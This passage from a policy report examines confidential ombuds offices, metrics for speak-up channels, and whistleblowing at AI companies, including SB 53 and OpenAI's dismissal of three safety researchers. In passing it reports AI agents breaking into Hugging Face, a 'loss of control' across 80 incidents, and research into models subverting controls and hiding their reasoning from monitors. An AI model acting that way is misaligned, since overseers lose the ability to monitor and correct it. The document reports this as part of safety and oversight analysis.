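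The last method is to describe the ombuds as a mediator, because nearly every state protects mediation. That description is plausible when the ombuds brings the engineer and her manager together, but much less so when the engineer comes alone to ask whether a fault is dangerous.

### The exception for imminent serious harm

Whatever a court decides about the privilege, an ombuds may choose to break confidentiality when silence could result in an "imminent risk of serious harm". Other exceptions come from outside the profession, such as laws that require people to report child abuse. Employers can also interpret "imminent risk" broadly. The International Ombuds Association says that a national security laboratory may include threats to national security, a university may include a pattern of serial harassment, and a company may include risks to sensitive proprietary information. An AI company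 could therefore end up with an exception that protects its trade secrets more clearly than it protects the public.

The exception works best when the danger is expected at a known time. If an employee says he will attack a colleague on Friday, the ombuds knows what may happen, when, and whom to warn.

The harm the engineer fears, like the harm from the nurse's understaffed night shifts, has no predictable date. Suppose she thinks the fault has a 0.5% chance each month of causing a mass dosing error that would kill about 20 people. She asks the ombuds to tell nobody, because only three people know about the fault. The chance of the error on any given day is about 1 in 6,000, so the harm does not look imminent on any day. Yet if nobody fixes the fault, the chance is about 6% over a year and 26% over five years. By the time the harm is plainly imminent, the agents may already be sending the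 wrong orders.

If the ombuds thinks there is a 10% chance that the man who threatens his colleague will kill one person this week, the expected number of deaths is 0.1. The engineer's fault has the same expected toll every month (0.5% × 20 deaths). Most ombuds would probably disclose the threat, and many would keep quiet about the fault. The difference is due to the word "imminent", which refers to how soon the harm may come, not to how many people it could kill or how long the danger will last.

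An ombuds could read the standard differently, because it refers to an imminent *risk*, and the risk from the fault exists today even though the harm may never come. But on that reading almost any safety hazard would qualify, and the promise of confidentiality would mean little to people with safety concerns. Scalia made a similar point about therapists in *Jaffee*, doubting that a privilege would be worth much if it vanished whenever a patient mentioned a harmful act.

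The ombuds also has no good way to check the engineer's 0.5% estimate, because an organizational ombuds does not investigate. One of the engineer's colleagues might put it at 0.05%. The risk from software faults with no history of accidents is especially hard to estimate, so the ombuds would be breaking a promise of confidentiality based on a guess. But people could die before a reliable figure is available.

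Even a legal privilege for ombuds would not settle what they should do when they learn of a danger in confidence. Federal courts disagree about whether the psychotherapy privilege has an exception for dangerous patients, according to *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, a legal reference text. Some courts distinguish a duty to warn someone from permission to testify in court. The same distinction would be useful for ombuds, because the law could let an ombuds warn the company about a dangerous fault while still stopping lawyers from using the reporting engineer's words against her.

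A company could also replace "imminent" with a numerical threshold, such as a 1% chance of a death within a year. The engineer's fault would easily exceed it, but so might many ordinary concerns in a hospital or a chemical plant, and some employees would avoid the ombuds as a result. A narrower rule would let the ombuds disclose the hazard but never who reported it. Because only three people know about the fault, even disclosing the hazard could identify her, so the ombuds would have to explain the rule before she described what she had found.

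## How to tell whether an intermediary works

The number of cases an office handles is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it works. Most offices publish that number, and outsiders tend to judge by it because intermediaries promise secrecy and the people they have helped can rarely come forward.

### Six links from the office to the hazard

A guardian can help the nurse on the thinly staffed night shifts only if she knows the guardian exists, trusts the guardian and makes a report, and somebody then changes the rota. If 100 nurses each notice a different danger, and each of these four steps succeeds four times out of five, only about 41 of the dangers get fixed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41), though no single step looks especially weak.

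The other two links are whether she gets an answer and whether she suffers detriment for reporting. They matter most for catching the next danger, because they affect whether she and her colleagues report again.

| Link | What an office could measure | Who measures something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know of the office | Share of staff who can name it | The NRC's inspector general, for the dissent procedures |
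| Staff trust it | Share who would feel safe using it | The NRC's inspector general; the NHS Staff Survey, for speaking up in general |
| Staff report | Share of people who saw a problem and reported it | The NHS Staff Survey, for violence and harassment; most offices only count reports |
| They get an answer | Time to an answer, and whether it dealt with the concern | The NRC, for time; the NHS Staff Survey, for feedback after incidents |
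| Nobody punishes them | Detriment among everyone who reported | Guardians and the Dutch Authority, only among people who come to them |
| Somebody fixes the hazard | Share of confirmed hazards that an outside check finds corrected | The Dutch Authority, without the outside check |

Some figures, such as web page views, do not show whether workers are reaching an intermediary. The National Guardian's Office recorded 154,893 views of its "Find My Guardian" page in its last full year, but some of those may have been guardians checking their own entries.

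The NHS Staff Survey also covers what happens after a report. In 2025, about 61% of respondents agreed that they get feedback on changes made after reported errors and incidents, according to Patient Safety Learning. That is about the same as in 2019. Patient Safety Learning's *National NHS staff survey 2019 results* gives 61.1% for that year, up from 54.1% in 2015. In 2025, 67.3% said their organisation acts to stop such incidents happening again, ranging from 54.79% in ambulance trusts to 75.91% in community trusts. These are opinions, which can be wrong if, for example, a nurse doesn't know that the pharmacy has changed its procedure.

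Quebec's student ombudsman, who hears complaints from pupils and parents, tracks what happens to his recommendations. He made 1,293 in 2024–25. Schools accepted 94.9% of them and carried out 94.7% of those they accepted, or about 90% of the total (National Student Ombudsman, 2026). An employer could publish these two rates as well. However, the ombudsman compiled the figures himself, and he made more recommendations than there were grounds for complaint, so a school could carry out most of them and still leave a problem unsolved.

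### Why the higher count can belong to the safer place

In the foreword to the 2025 annual report of the National Guardian's Office, the health minister Zubir Ahmed wrote that an 18.6% rise in cases showed the network's "continuing and growing value". The rise could also mean that there were more problems to report.

The number of reports is the number of hazards multiplied by the share of hazards that staff report. Imagine two hospitals of the same size:

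| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 400 | 150 |
| Share that staff report | 10% | 80% |
| Reports | 40 | 120 |
| Hazards nobody reports | 360 | 30 |

Hospital B receives three times as many reports as Hospital A but has fewer than half as many hazards. Its managers are unaware of 30 hazards, while Hospital A's managers are unaware of 360.

Different assumptions can produce the same counts but the opposite conclusion. If A had 50 hazards and its staff reported 80% of them, it would receive 40 reports. If B had 1,200 hazards and its staff reported 10%, it would receive 120. B has fewer hazards than A only if its staff report more than three times as large a share of them. That share can't exceed 100%, so if A's staff report over a third of their hazards, A must have fewer. Even a rough estimate of the reporting rate therefore makes the count much more useful.

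This assumes that each report describes a different, real hazard, but five nurses may report the same rota, and some reports will be mistaken.

According to the NHS Staff Survey, the share of staff experiencing harassment, bullying or abuse who said that they or a colleague had reported it rose from 48.89% in 2021 to 54.89% in 2025 (NHS, 2026). Over the same years, the share of staff harassed by patients or the public fell from 27.82% to 25.25%. If the reporting rate applied equally to that group, about 136 in every 1,000 staff would have had a reported experience of such harassment in 2021 and 139 in 2025, a slight rise even though harassment fell by 9%. This is only an approximation, because the reporting question also covers harassment by managers and colleagues.

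Rising numbers elsewhere are equally hard to interpret. Whistleblowing claims at UK employment tribunals have risen steeply, and experts interviewed for *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) said the cause could be better speak-up channels, worse corporate governance or workers using AI to complain faster.

Submission counts alone can mislead, because a busy office may also be falling behind. Canada's public sector integrity commissioner investigates wrongdoing and reprisals in the federal government. Her office received 245 submissions in 2022 and 638 in 2025, while completed investigations fell from 26 to 17, according to CityNews' *Watchdog says funding needed to avoid the 'collapse' of whistle-blowing* (2026). Completed investigations per 100 submissions therefore fell from about 11 to fewer than three. Many submissions fall outside the commissioner's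 remit, and the 2022 total included older files, so the true decline in service is probably smaller.

### Detriment among people who sought help

The Dutch Authority's nine-in-ten figure and the English guardians' 2.6% both leave out people who raised a concern without contacting an office. Two imaginary companies show how much that can matter:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People who raise a concern | 1,000 | 1,000 |
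| People the company punishes for it | 50 | 300 |
| True detriment rate | 5% | 30% |
| Punished people who seek help | 36 | 120 |
| Other people who seek help | 4 | 80 |
| Detriment rate among those who seek help | 90% | 60% |

Company A looks worse than Company B but punishes one sixth as many people. Company A's employees contact the office only when something has gone wrong. Company B's employees know the risk, so many ask for advice before anything has happened to them.

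Guardians' data probably has the opposite bias, because many people come to them before the employer has had time to retaliate. The figure also depends on the guardian's judgement, since the national office, quoted in The Independent, describes these as cases in which the person "may be experiencing detriment". The percentage, which Ahmed found "particularly encouraging", could fall simply because more people with routine complaints came forward.

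A better measure would compare everyone who raised a concern, including those who went only to their manager, with colleagues in similar jobs. It would cover departures, promotions and appraisals over about two years. Small numbers would still make the results hard to interpret. If 20 people raise concerns and 10% of staff leave in a normal year, about two of the 20 would be expected to leave, but there is about a 13% chance of four or more departures without any retaliation. An organisation with so few cases would have to combine several years of data to draw a conclusion.

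### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

The strongest quantitative evidence on internal reporting is Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained nearly two million reports from a company that provides reporting systems to more than 1,000 US public firms. The reports covered accounting, harassment, workplace safety, theft and other misconduct, but Stubben and Welch did not see names or the text of the reports. They judged how actively each firm used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them, then compared this with the firm's later legal record.

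*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares firms one standard deviation apart in their use of internal whistleblowing systems, roughly the gap between an average firm and a clearly active one. In a sample that then included a little over 900 companies, the more active firm had about 4% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid about 9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The published article also reports fewer and smaller government fines for more active firms.

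Stubben and Welch point out that if serious problems caused both reports and lawsuits, firms with more reports should have had more lawsuits, but they found that these firms had fewer. That is a good argument against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign. However, well-run firms may both encourage reporting and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch's results make this plausible, since firms that used their reporting systems more were more profitable and, in a subsample, firms with weak corporate governance used their systems less. Measuring lawsuits after the reports helps establish the order of events, but a firm that was well run in one year was probably well run in the next.

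Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of safety. A company could use early warnings to remove a hazard, or to settle quietly with the people who complained about it, and either would reduce its legal costs. The study covers reporting systems that lead to management, so it provides no direct evidence about neutral ombuds or advocates.

Evidence on reports to outsiders points the same way. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used US government records of whistleblower cases and found that accused firms misreported their finances less than comparison firms for at least two years afterward. This design at least starts from a definite event, the allegation. But an allegation to the government may bring investigators as well as information, and the investigators may have caused the improvement.

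### Did attitudes move as guardian cases grew?

Between 2021/22 and 2024/25, the yearly number of guardian cases rose by 87%. The NHS Staff Survey asked the same four questions about speaking up every autumn from 2021 to 2025:

| Share of staff who agree | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.17% | 72.07% | 71.47% | 71.56% | 71.10% |
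| Confident the organisation would address that concern | 59.52% | 56.75% | 56.86% | 56.82% | 55.49% |
| Feel safe to speak up about anything | 62.08% | 61.54% | 62.35% | 61.83% | 60.29% |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 49.77% | 48.66% | 50.06% | 49.51% | 47.59% |

All four answers were at their lowest in 2025. Most of the fall on clinical concerns came in 2022, when the share of staff who felt secure raising them returned to a level last seen in 2019, according to HSJ's *Leap in staff scared to report safety concerns* (2023). The share who felt safe to speak up about anything had been higher in 2020, at 65.6%, HSJ also reported. Guardians became much busier, but national confidence did not visibly rise. The National Guardian's Office itself asked in *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) whether progress had stalled, and called for "consequences for inaction".

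These percentages come from a single edition of the survey. The NHS re-weights earlier years to make them comparable, so the 2021 figure for clinical concerns differs from the 74.9% first published. The 2025 survey had 766,285 respondents. Patient Safety Learning gives a total of 729,423, which covers only those who answered online.

But the flat trend doesn't show that guardians failed. The NHS invited more than 1.5 million staff to take part in the 2025 survey, so even a record 38,158 cases would involve at most about 2.5% of them. If every case had changed a different doubter's mind, the national figure would have risen by only about 2.5 points. If one in three had, the rise would have been less than a point. Other influences on morale could easily hide a change that small.

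Those other influences were strong in 2025. The share of staff who would recommend their organisation as a place to work fell from 60.79% to 58.05%, and Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure staffing levels wellbeing and engagement* found that engagement had declined across sectors and roles. General discontent therefore probably explains part of the fall in speaking-up scores. However, the share who said their immediate manager takes effective action on their problems rose from 64.73% in 2021 to 68.08% in 2025. Staff seem to trust their immediate manager more than they did, and the wider organisation less. These national figures cannot show whether confidence would have fallen further without guardians.

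The survey also has no question about whether respondents have used a guardian. Only 49% of the staff invited in 2025 took part, and the results exclude people whom a trust dismissed or drove out before the survey.

Comparing trusts would be a better test. Guardians' hours vary widely, so researchers could check whether trusts that gave their guardian more time improved more afterward than similar trusts that did not. Speaking-up scores probably reflect something real about a trust, since *Fear and Futility* by the National Guardian's Office found that trusts with higher scores tend to have better CQC ratings. But the two measures are not fully independent, because the CQC uses the survey behind the scores to help decide what to inspect, according to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*.

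### Five figures an office could publish

**Awareness and trust.** An office could have an outside firm survey staff anonymously, then publish the share who can name the office and would use it. An employer could inflate this share by advertising the office the week before the survey, or by hinting that a low score would bring unwelcome attention. Keeping the survey date unannounced helps, and the office should also publish the response rate.

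**The reporting rate.** The same survey could ask who saw a safety problem in the past year and whether they raised it with anyone. The share who did is the reporting rate. It is a better measure than the raw number of reports, which executives can push up or down. *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, on the website of NAVEX, which sells hotlines, describes leadership teams whose stated goal was zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal if its employees don't know the hotline exists. The reporting rate is harder to fake, but an employer could still raise it by narrowing the definition of a safety problem to leave out some unreported ones, so the wording should stay the same every year.

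The office could report the median wait for an answer and the share of people still waiting after 90 days. Staff could game the median by sending quick, empty replies, so the office should also ask each person whether the answer dealt with the concern. It must count open cases too, because if it answers nine easy concerns in five days each and leaves a tenth concern open for a year, the average for closed cases is still five days.

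**Hazards fixed** is the share of confirmed hazards that somebody has corrected. An office can raise this share by turning away hard cases or by counting half-solved problems as solved, so an outside auditor should inspect a random sample of cases, including ones the office rejected. Auditors already do comparable work on retaliation complaints. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (September 2026) recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security resolve them on time.

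The last figure, the **detriment gap**, compares what happened to people who raised concerns with what happened to similar colleagues. An employer could keep retaliation out of this figure by disguising a dismissal as a voluntary resignation or by waiting until the follow-up period ends. Counting every departure, whatever the stated reason, addresses the first problem, and a longer follow-up period makes waiting harder.

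The privacy risk lies mainly in small groups. If an office hides the figure for a team of three but publishes the company total and every other team's figure, anyone can subtract to find the missing number. The office would have to hide at least one more team's figure or publish only the total. It could also withhold figures for groups smaller than ten and combine several years until a group is large enough. The outside auditor should hold the detailed records, and the office should set these rules in advance so that managers cannot cite privacy to withhold figures only in bad years.

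## Speak-up channels at AI companies today

Suppose the engineer who thinks her company's drug-ordering agents could send hospitals the wrong doses works at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. She can tell her manager and probably use a hotline. Outsiders know much less about what happens next, because the companies have published little about how their internal channels work and even less about the results.

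### What the companies offer their staff

OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. It published its whistleblowing policy that October, a few months after insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such reports. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

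Transformer found the policy general, with few specific protections. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a dismissed employee may lose a large future payout. Reports also go through the legal team, which would defend the company if the engineer later sued. She should therefore treat reporting there as notifying the company, not as seeking confidential advice.

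In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous AI capabilities, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer would go to the board. This channel helps an employee who thinks the company skipped a promised test, but a fault in a hospital product might not breach the policy. In December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish a fuller whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer.

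Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that offer helplines and forbid retaliation. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, are publicly traded, so US law also requires their audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. These codes and the law were not written for concerns about AI models. Neither Alphabet nor Meta answered Transformer's questions about whether it would publish a whistleblowing policy for AI.

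Transformer's article does not mention an ombuds at any of the four companies. A company could have one without advertising it, but employees cannot use an office they do not know about.

Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish their policies, along with figures on how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing these figures. Koch also said that an AI company he did not name had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

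### The anonymous channel that California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to give certain employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

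The company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. That exception addresses a problem at Barclays, where the chief executive received a summary of a case about him. Employees who expect to be ignored can demand the monthly updates.

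However, the duty covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A dosing error in hospital software is probably not on the list, so the company could refuse to take the engineer's report through this channel.

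SB 53 is more useful when a company breaks its safety promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a breach of the framework even if nobody is in immediate danger. Before the act, many of companies' safety promises were voluntary, so a whistleblower might have been unable to cite a violation of the law.

The act does not define a "reasonable" process or require anyone independent to run it, so a company could apparently send every anonymous report to its own lawyers.

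The act also bans retaliation against the same employees for taking such concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The act does not list outside safety groups as protected recipients, so any protection for an employee who takes the same concern to one must come from outside the act.

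The attorney general must publish an anonymised report on the disclosures the office has reviewed, starting by 1 January 2027. The report will not cover concerns employees raised only inside their companies. A federal bill, which Transformer thought unlikely to pass soon, would add protections nationwide.

### The European AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a tool on 24 November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. The tool encrypts reports and accepts them in any official EU language. People can stay anonymous while the office uses the tool to ask them questions and update them on progress.

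The AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act, but the Commission gave 2 August 2026 as the date when this would apply. People who used the tool in its first eight months had to rely on anonymity for protection, unless what they reported also breached another EU law that the directive already covered.

An engineer in California can also use the tool, but European protection would probably do little for her if her employer dismissed her there. The tool delivers a report to a regulator but doesn't provide an adviser, whereas the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority would help her decide whether she had a case and how to word it before she told anyone who could act on it.

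### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of how it happened.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its records of the attack. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI assigned Korbak to the team working with them, and he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

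Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and people can read it to catch misbehaviour. The researchers were also worried that some new designs under discussion would hide more of that reasoning. Balesni wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets first.

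On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete themselves. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same hour.

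The researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The two sides disagree on most of what matters:

| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What is public |
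|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes, its investigation found breaches of clear policies | No, they never shared confidential information with outsiders | No findings, and no description of the information |
| Were their contacts with outside evaluators allowed? | Using Signal was not approved, but was not the sole reason | The contacts were part of their work, and board members and executives knew of them | Korbak had an official role with METR; no written permission to use Signal |
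| What did Wang do wrong? | It had no problem with her access to an executive's email as such | OpenAI told her she had opened the email repeatedly; she says she opened one message by mistake and reported it | No access records |
| Did their safety advocacy cost them their jobs? | No, it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | Yes, they believe the stated reasons were a pretext | No document that shows the motive |

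Korbak's official role is the best evidence for the researchers' side. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. OpenAI's best evidence is the Signal chats, because moving work conversations to an unapproved app can break a rule even if the messages were harmless. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers, and without them both sides have less proof.

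OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a reasonable ground for not publishing its findings, but if the researchers' account is right, it does not explain why the company gave them nothing in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

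OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, unlike the chief executive of Barclays, who was trying to identify the author of a complaint about himself. But searching personal phones can expose protected contacts as easily as improper ones. If one of the three had used Signal to message a regulator, OpenAI's security staff might have seen those messages too. An independent person could have checked the phones for the suspected leak and told the company only about relevant messages.

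### Whether the researchers used an internal channel

The researchers did raise concerns inside the company. Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, then took his own version to the board member and the executive. Korbak told colleagues he feared METR would not get enough access. They were talking to people who had the power to act, and Balesni had direct access to people many employees could never reach.

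The Wall Street Journal does not report that any of the researchers used the hotline or made a formal report under the whistleblowing policy. An informal conversation leaves less proof of what an employee warned about and when, which matters for their legal position. SB 53 may protect a disclosure to an executive with authority over the employee, but a court would have to decide whether a worry about future model designs amounted to a specific and substantial danger. If the researchers could show that it did, and that raising it contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence for its own account of why it dismissed them. SB 53 would not protect their conversations with Greenblatt.

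An earlier dismissal also involved the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says human resources gave him an official warning after he sent the board a memo about security, according to *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 blog post by thezvi. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. An employee deciding whether to write to the board will probably have heard of both cases, though two disputed cases do not establish a pattern and OpenAI denies retaliating in the recent one.

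### What has happened since

The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to support open discussion between its staff and outside researchers. It also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

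Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has published a survey of its staff that could test the claim. It is still plausible, because the US nuclear regulator's study of its own staff concluded that even perceived reprisal may keep people quiet. OpenAI could commission an anonymous outside survey to find out more, and publish the results.

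On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November.

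The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If that account is accurate, the employees reached the right people and got an answer, but the hazard remained. A better hotline could have changed that only if someone not responsible for the product schedule had been able to review the executives' decision.

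California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to his office, among other recipients.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work as embedded assessors, which are outside evaluators with continuing access to a company's systems and some of its staff.

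- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone could detect it, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
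- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most relevant to employees. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

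Suppose the engineer with the dosing fault works at OpenAI, is not on the list, and writes to someone at Apollo. Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before she can explain the problem. OpenAI then knows that she went to an outsider, and if only three people know about the fault, it can probably guess why. A neutral ombuds would have kept even her visit secret. She would be taking this risk weeks after OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact for another outside evaluator. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors "what's really going on".

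Even if Apollo does talk to her, it cannot publish anything based on the conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. These safeguards protect the report's readers, but the engineer's account may still have little effect unless her employer agrees with it or she can point Apollo to the evidence.

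Apollo also has a different job from an intermediary. It tests claims about models, so a fault in hospital software may fall outside its scope. It has no role in advising her, following up her concern or protecting her if the company retaliates. Its staff are also due to leave after four months, perhaps before any retaliation shows up in her next appraisal.

An assessor can be more useful to staff if it can hear their concerns without giving the company their names, as Little Harbor could when it was the overseer at the Millstone nuclear plant. Apollo has the right to publish its findings, but unlike Little Harbor, it has no regulator backing it.

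OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can obtain statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

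OpenAI has a fair case for some control. A casual conversation could reveal a design worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and an unconfirmed remark from one employee could be wrong. But OpenAI could protect its secrets by limiting what employees may disclose, without requiring notice of who wants to talk. The option of asking permission to speak to an unlisted employee also does not help someone who needs to keep her request secret from the company.

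Critics quoted by NPR and in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the assessors have much less access than Altman promised. For example, they cannot read internal Slack messages, so they cannot see which worries employees are already discussing.

Anthropic's agreement with METR allows more sharing by default. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR's staff get office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic's employees should share information with them except in certain categories. One is model architectures, because the company considers the risk of leaks too high. The OpenAI researchers were worried about model architectures, so an Anthropic employee with the same concern might not be able to explain it fully to METR either.

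## Designs for an independent ombudsperson for AI employees

Several proposals would give AI employees an independent place to take a safety concern. Most describe a reporting channel, and few include a person who would advise the employee and follow up.

### What insiders and campaigners have proposed

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by Saunders, one of the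 signatories, presents this process as the route for confidential information related to a concern. The letter did not specify who would run the independent organisation, who would pay for it or whether a company would have to answer it.

That September *MIT Technology Review* published *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024). A hotline could advise callers or take formal reports, and callers need to know which before they start talking. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California passed SB 53, recommends that any federal law set up a formal reporting process, either a hotline or a government office that receives disclosures and perhaps responds to them. A single secure channel might also ease companies' fears about trade secrets, especially if the law protected only reports made through it. But under such a law, an employee who reported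 to anyone else would lose her protection.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded by Karl Koch, already does part of an intermediary's job. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously question independent technical experts without revealing confidential information. The Initiative also keeps a list of lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants towards whistleblowers' defence. These services can help employees decide whether their concerns are reasonable, but they cannot make a company reply.

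The initiative's guide for lawmakers, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), comes closest to describing an internal office. It recommends an anonymous channel governed by the board and independent of the executives and the legal team. SB 53 already requires the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that the guide proposes, but not independence from the company's lawyers or the option of reporting directly to the board. The guide also recommends that any government body receiving reports have AI experts and publish anonymised figures on outcomes and waiting times.

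Ganz and Koch seem undecided about protecting employees who go public. In the PDF of their guide, they advise US lawmakers against it because no US law has done so. In the web version, they write that an excellent bill would protect these employees at least when the danger is imminent and material.

Companies have promised a different kind of outside scrutiny. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of the four commitments in the voluntary accord OpenAI signed in September is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

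### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the main federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would ban employers from retaliating against current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of these.

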